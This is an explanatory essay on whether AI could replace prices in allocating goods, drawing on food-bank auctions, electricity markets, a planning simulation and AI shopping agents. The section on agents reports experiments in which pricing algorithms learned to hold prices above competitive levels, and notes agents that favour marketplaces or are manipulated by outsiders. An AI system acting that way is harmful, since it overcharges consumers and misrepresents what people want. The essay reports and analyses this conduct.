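Keeping shops open does much less to answer Mises's objection about production goods. Sales of boots would not show whether a new leather-cutting machine would be more useful in the boot factory or in a saddlery. Pirrong adds that even private firms struggle to find out what their own employees know, and design accounting systems and pay schemes partly to draw out that knowledge. He reasonably asks why AI would find this easy, though large firms manage to operate despite the problem.

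A planner could also run experiments. In a city of a million households that receive standard parcels, the planner could choose 10,000 at random each month, give them tokens instead, and vary the prices they face. Like an A/B test, this would keep producing new evidence about average demand, but it would show less about any particular household that had not been chosen. If the households with tokens were happier with what they got, the others would reasonably ask why they could not choose too.

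Some evidence of people's preferences doesn't depend on payment. Evgeny Morozov's New Left Review essay *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* argues that digital "feedback infrastructure" could help the left match production to consumption better than competition and prices do. Complaints, returned goods and library loans would continue if selling stopped. They would show that people dislike a kettle or like a novel, but usually not what people would give up to get a better kettle, which a planner with too few kettles also needs to know.

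### Food banks that bid with artificial money

Feeding America, a US charity, receives truckloads of food from manufacturers and retailers and passes them on to more than 200 regional food banks. In 2005 it switched from assigning the food centrally to letting food banks bid for it. Canice Prendergast, an economist who was on the committee that designed the bidding system, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

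Under the old system, the food banks waited in a queue, ordered by how much food they had received relative to the number of poor people in their area. When a load came in, Feeding America offered it to the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse. A refusal counted against the food bank as if it had taken the load.

The queue worked as its designers wanted: if one area's measured need was 1% higher than another's, its food bank received about 1% more food. But the system treated a pound of potatoes as equal to a pound of cereal, and it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks handled. It knew little about the other three-quarters, so it could not tell which food banks already had plenty of milk or no room left in the fridge.

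Under the new Choice System, food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. Feeding America gives more shares to areas with greater need. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder for each load wins and pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America distributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

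The bids soon produced prices very different from those in a supermarket. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, an exchange rate nobody at headquarters had known. Many food banks already had so much produce from local donors that more was worth almost nothing to them.

Food banks then specialised. The table shows Prendergast's estimates of what an average food bank would have received each year under the old system and what two groups of food banks chose under the new one, assuming both groups spent the same share of their budgets.

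| | Cheaper foods, such as produce and drinks | More expensive foods, such as cereal and pasta |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 1.91 million lb | 0.57 million lb |
| **Food banks that favoured expensive foods** | 1.15 million lb | 0.69 million lb |
| **Food banks that favoured cheap foods** | 2.30 million lb | 0.51 million lb |

Food banks already well supplied from other sources gave up large amounts of produce for a little more cereal, and poorly supplied ones did the reverse. The well-supplied ones also left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Many food banks' needs changed within a couple of months, so a one-off survey would have missed much of the gain.

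Prendergast (2022) estimated in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that moving food to where it was more useful raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year by collecting food from closer to home, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

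In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used a model of bidding to simulate what would have happened under the old queue. He estimated that the Choice System did as much good as a 32.7% increase in food. About 36% of this gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% came from allocating many loads at once, so that food banks could see everything on offer that day. A central office could perhaps have achieved some of the second gain without prices by showing food banks the whole list and asking them to rank the loads.

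Altmann also found that the old system made food banks about three times as willing to accept any load they were offered, because they did not know when the next offer would come. An AI system trained on those acceptances would have inferred that food banks wanted almost everything. Even accurate records would have reflected the rules of the queue as well as the food banks' needs.

### What the food banks' prices support

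These results support Hayek's 1945 argument that prices can gather scattered local knowledge. According to a commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, Feeding America did not know under the old system which food banks had hot dogs but no buns.

But the results do not show that prices need private ownership or real money. No food bank could exchange its shares for dollars, and the charity decided how many shares each received. John Arnold, a food-bank director on the design committee, told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but later became one of the system's keenest supporters. Prendergast describes the experience "not as a victory for markets per se" but as an example of a system that reveals choices and is designed with fairness in mind.

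Ordinary markets still played some part. Companies donated the food, and food banks paid real money to transport it. Food banks could also sell their own surplus to each other and keep the shares they earned, which gave them something like an owner's incentive. They sold about 12 million pounds of food a year this way, a small part of the 300 million that Feeding America allocates.

The comparison was also between the auctions and a queue, not a modern AI system. Prendergast argues that, with the information Feeding America had, even a better central system would have fallen far short of the auctions. It might have done better with more information, such as automatic reports from every warehouse.

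Altmann's work suggests what AI could do here and why the dependence claim matters. He had data on 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, including losing bids, but no records of what the food banks had in stock, so he inferred their stocks from their bids. A food bank that had just won a load of pasta, for instance, would bid less for pasta until it had given the load out. He estimated that changes in stocks explained 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding.

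If Feeding America used such a model to assign food directly, food banks would no longer have to bid, but there would be no new bids from which to infer their stocks, and the estimates would soon be out of date. It could ask food banks to report their stocks instead, but a food bank that understated its pasta might be sent more. Under the auctions, a food bank that bids high for pasta it doesn't need has fewer shares left to bid on other food.

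Prices still do not show who needs something most. In November 2025, the Food Bank for Central & Northeast Missouri sought baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. According to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025), it won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula to a New York food bank that bid 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had. The price showed that formula was much scarcer than snacks relative to demand, but not whether babies in New York needed it more than babies in Missouri.

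### Electricity prices set by an algorithm

American electricity markets use real money and mostly private suppliers, but a central computer sets the prices. The operator ranks power plants by their offer prices and runs the cheapest ones that can meet demand. ISO New England's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) explains that every plant that runs receives the price offered by the most expensive plant needed.

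Suppose a wind farm offers 100 megawatts at $0 a megawatt-hour, a gas plant offers 200 at $40 and an oil plant offers 100 at $120. At noon people need 250 megawatts, so the wind farm and the gas plant run, and both receive $40. At six in the evening people need 320 megawatts. The oil plant has to supply the last 20, so all three receive $120.

At six o'clock the gas plant would gain nothing by offering its power at $60, because it receives $120 anyway. At noon, though, it could raise the price by asking for more, because the next cheapest plant charges $120. Suppliers therefore need to face enough competition before the auction gives them a good reason to reveal their true costs.

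Real operators also have to account for the limited capacity of power lines and for plants that take hours to start. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set* describes computer models that make this selection every five minutes. According to Knowledge Problem's *Prices, Commands, and the Flexible Grid, Part 1*, the marginal values from such models become prices that vary by time and place. If a full power line keeps cheap wind power out of a city, the operator has to run a more expensive plant nearby, and the price in the city rises.

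Pirrong compares these auctions to Lange and Lerner's market socialism and to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras's imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices until supply matches demand. Pirrong notes that operators have to keep revising their schedules because conditions can change from minute to minute.

The auctions also show where his dependence claim needs qualifying. The computer cannot produce a schedule without fresh bids and offers, so central allocation does not by itself cut off the evidence. A system would cut it off if it stopped asking for binding offers and predicted them instead. But unlike the food banks, many of the bidders have their own money at stake, so the auctions provide little evidence about how well planning would work without private owners.

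Wholesale auctions also reveal little about individual households. Most households pay the same price for electricity all day, so someone who runs her dishwasher at six o'clock has not shown that she would pay $120 a megawatt-hour to do so. Van Benthem's *The Efficiency of Dynamic Electricity Prices* uses data from all seven American wholesale markets to examine ways to bring household prices closer to costs. The two most common time-varying plans each correct only about 10% of the mispricing, and more complex plans based on past prices often make things worse. Charging the current price, with an upper limit, could achieve most of the possible gains, so live prices do better here than a schedule based on stored ones.

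### A simulated contest between planning and markets

Electricity and food are single sectors. To compare whole economies, Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examined a computer simulation in which a planner and two kinds of market faced the same invented economies. Each economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. ("Polycentric" describes systems with several partly independent centres of decision.)

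The planner uses a method developed by the economist Wassily Leontief, which starts from the fact that industries use up each other's products. If *x* lists how much each industry makes, *d* lists what final users want, and the matrix *A* lists how much of each product the others require, then

*x* = *Ax* + *d*.

Suppose a unit of steel requires 0.2 units of electricity, and a unit of electricity requires 0.1 units of steel. Final users want nine units of steel and eight of electricity. The planner has to order ten of each, because making ten units of electricity uses one unit of steel, and making ten units of steel uses two units of electricity. A computer can solve the same problem for thousands of products.

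Fernández Salguero scored each system by its losses, which included unmet demand, inequality, poor quality and pollution, so lower scores are better. The second market had stronger forms of insurance against price changes and of *arbitrage*, which means buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive.

| | Ten main economies | Five economies held back for testing |
|---|---|---|
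| **Planner** | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| **Market** | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| **Market with more arbitrage and insurance** | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every economy, but Fernández Salguero warns that this does not show that planning is superior, because several features of the simulation favoured the planner. The planner knew how much of each product was needed to make the others, whereas the firms did not use that information. In a typical economy, 40.7% of sectors had no firm assigned to them. The simulation fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. The economies held back for testing were also largely of the same kinds as the main ones.

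The simulation can therefore show that the software works and that researchers could test such claims in a shared setting. Its result is hardly surprising, since a planner with a production table should outperform a market in which two-fifths of the industries have no producers.

The simulation also cannot test the dependence claim, because it gives the planner an estimate of what people want, with some error, whether or not anyone in the simulated economy has bought anything. A proper test would give the planner only the evidence that people would produce under planning, such as complaints, answers to questions or purchases with tokens. It would also let tastes change, to see how quickly the planner's estimates went wrong. Fernández Salguero includes changing preferences among the attacks on each system, but does not make the planner find out about the changes.

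### AI agents that shop for people

AI may also replace human trade without a central planner, if people let software buy and sell for them. Morozov's essay quotes an example from the book *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge, in which a shopper needs a frying pan. Her past purchases show an app that she has an induction hob, and her review of her last pan shows that she cares about the coating. The app searches online shops, negotiates a discount and lets her buy the pan with one tap.

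The book argues that prices reduce complicated wants to a single number, while data can communicate the details directly. Passengers on the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, for instance, can say how chatty they want to be. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) also describes the amount participants can report as the latest constraint on market design, following earlier constraints from traders' rationality, speed and control over the order of transactions. If agents can report more, a market might match people with goods better than a price alone allows, provided the agents correctly represent what people want.

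Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two kinds of harm when AI agents do not act on consumers' preferences. The agent buys the wrong things for its consumer, and prices may stop reflecting what people want, which affects everyone. They argue that the second harm will not occur if each consumer has little effect on prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

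Suppose 10,000 households each want four packets of coffee a month, but each household's agent independently buys either three packets or five, with equal probability. Every household gets the wrong amount, but total purchases will almost always be within 300 packets of the correct 40,000, so the price of coffee will hardly change. If the agents instead share a bias and all buy five packets, sales rise to 50,000, the price goes up and growers plant more coffee, although nobody wants more than before.

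Agents' mistakes seem unlikely to be independent if millions of people use agents built on the same few models. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might favour certain marketplaces, or that outsiders might manipulate them. Human shoppers share biases too, as the misleading label on Fay's cereal bar showed, so agents' errors should be compared with the ones people already make. In a model by Dai and Koh, shared errors that distort agents' choices can even lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off.

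Agents that set prices or bargain create other gaps between prices and what people want. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned in experiments to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite real-world evidence of this from German petrol stations after 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms tried too few alternatives, and forcing them to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh also cite a 2025 bargaining experiment in which Zhu and colleagues found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get. If such differences persist, the price someone pays will depend partly on which agent she uses.

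Small errors also matter more when a choice depends on many characteristics. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which an AI "clone" of each person searches an unlimited number of other clones for a good match, such as a partner. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two other people than by relying on a slightly inaccurate clone. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that agents will do better at simple purchases, such as printer paper, than at choices that involve many characteristics, such as choosing a flatmate.

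### Will AI traders make the economy harder to predict?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, thinks AI agents will make central planning harder. Any system that tries to predict the economy has to predict what other AI systems will do, and he doesn't expect any system to be far enough ahead of its rivals to do that. As AI becomes more powerful, the economy it has to predict also becomes more complex.

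This is a good argument against a planner that tries to forecast a market full of AI traders. It is weaker against a planner that replaces the traders, because there would be no trading left to forecast. That planner would still face Pirrong's problem of missing data. More capable agents may make some behaviour easier to predict. If most shoppers used the same app, someone with a copy of it could often predict what they would buy. Tabarrok's conclusion therefore depends on agents being varied and competitive, as well as numerous.

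Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, warns that AI agents can learn how humans think and respond, while humans may not be able to understand or anticipate the agents. Prices could then become harder to interpret and carry less information. He proposes keeping some markets separate as a fallback. Tabarrok expects AI agents to help form prices, but if Brunnermeier is right, those prices may be less useful to the people who see them.

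Agents could also weaken the evidence about what individuals want, even if trade continues. Suppose an app buys a ceramic pan because the user bought one last time. The new receipt looks like a second choice of ceramic, but it mostly records the app's guess based on the first. After five such purchases, a system learning from the receipts might find strong evidence of a lasting preference, though the user made only one real decision. Checking only whether each choice had consequences would miss this problem, because the user paid for every pan.

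Her single tap adds some information, because she could have refused, but people often accept a suggestion that is good enough. The app would learn more by occasionally letting her choose between two pans it considers equally suitable, or by tracking which purchases she returns. Shops could also record whether a person or an agent picked each product, so that later users of the data could give the agent's choices less weight.
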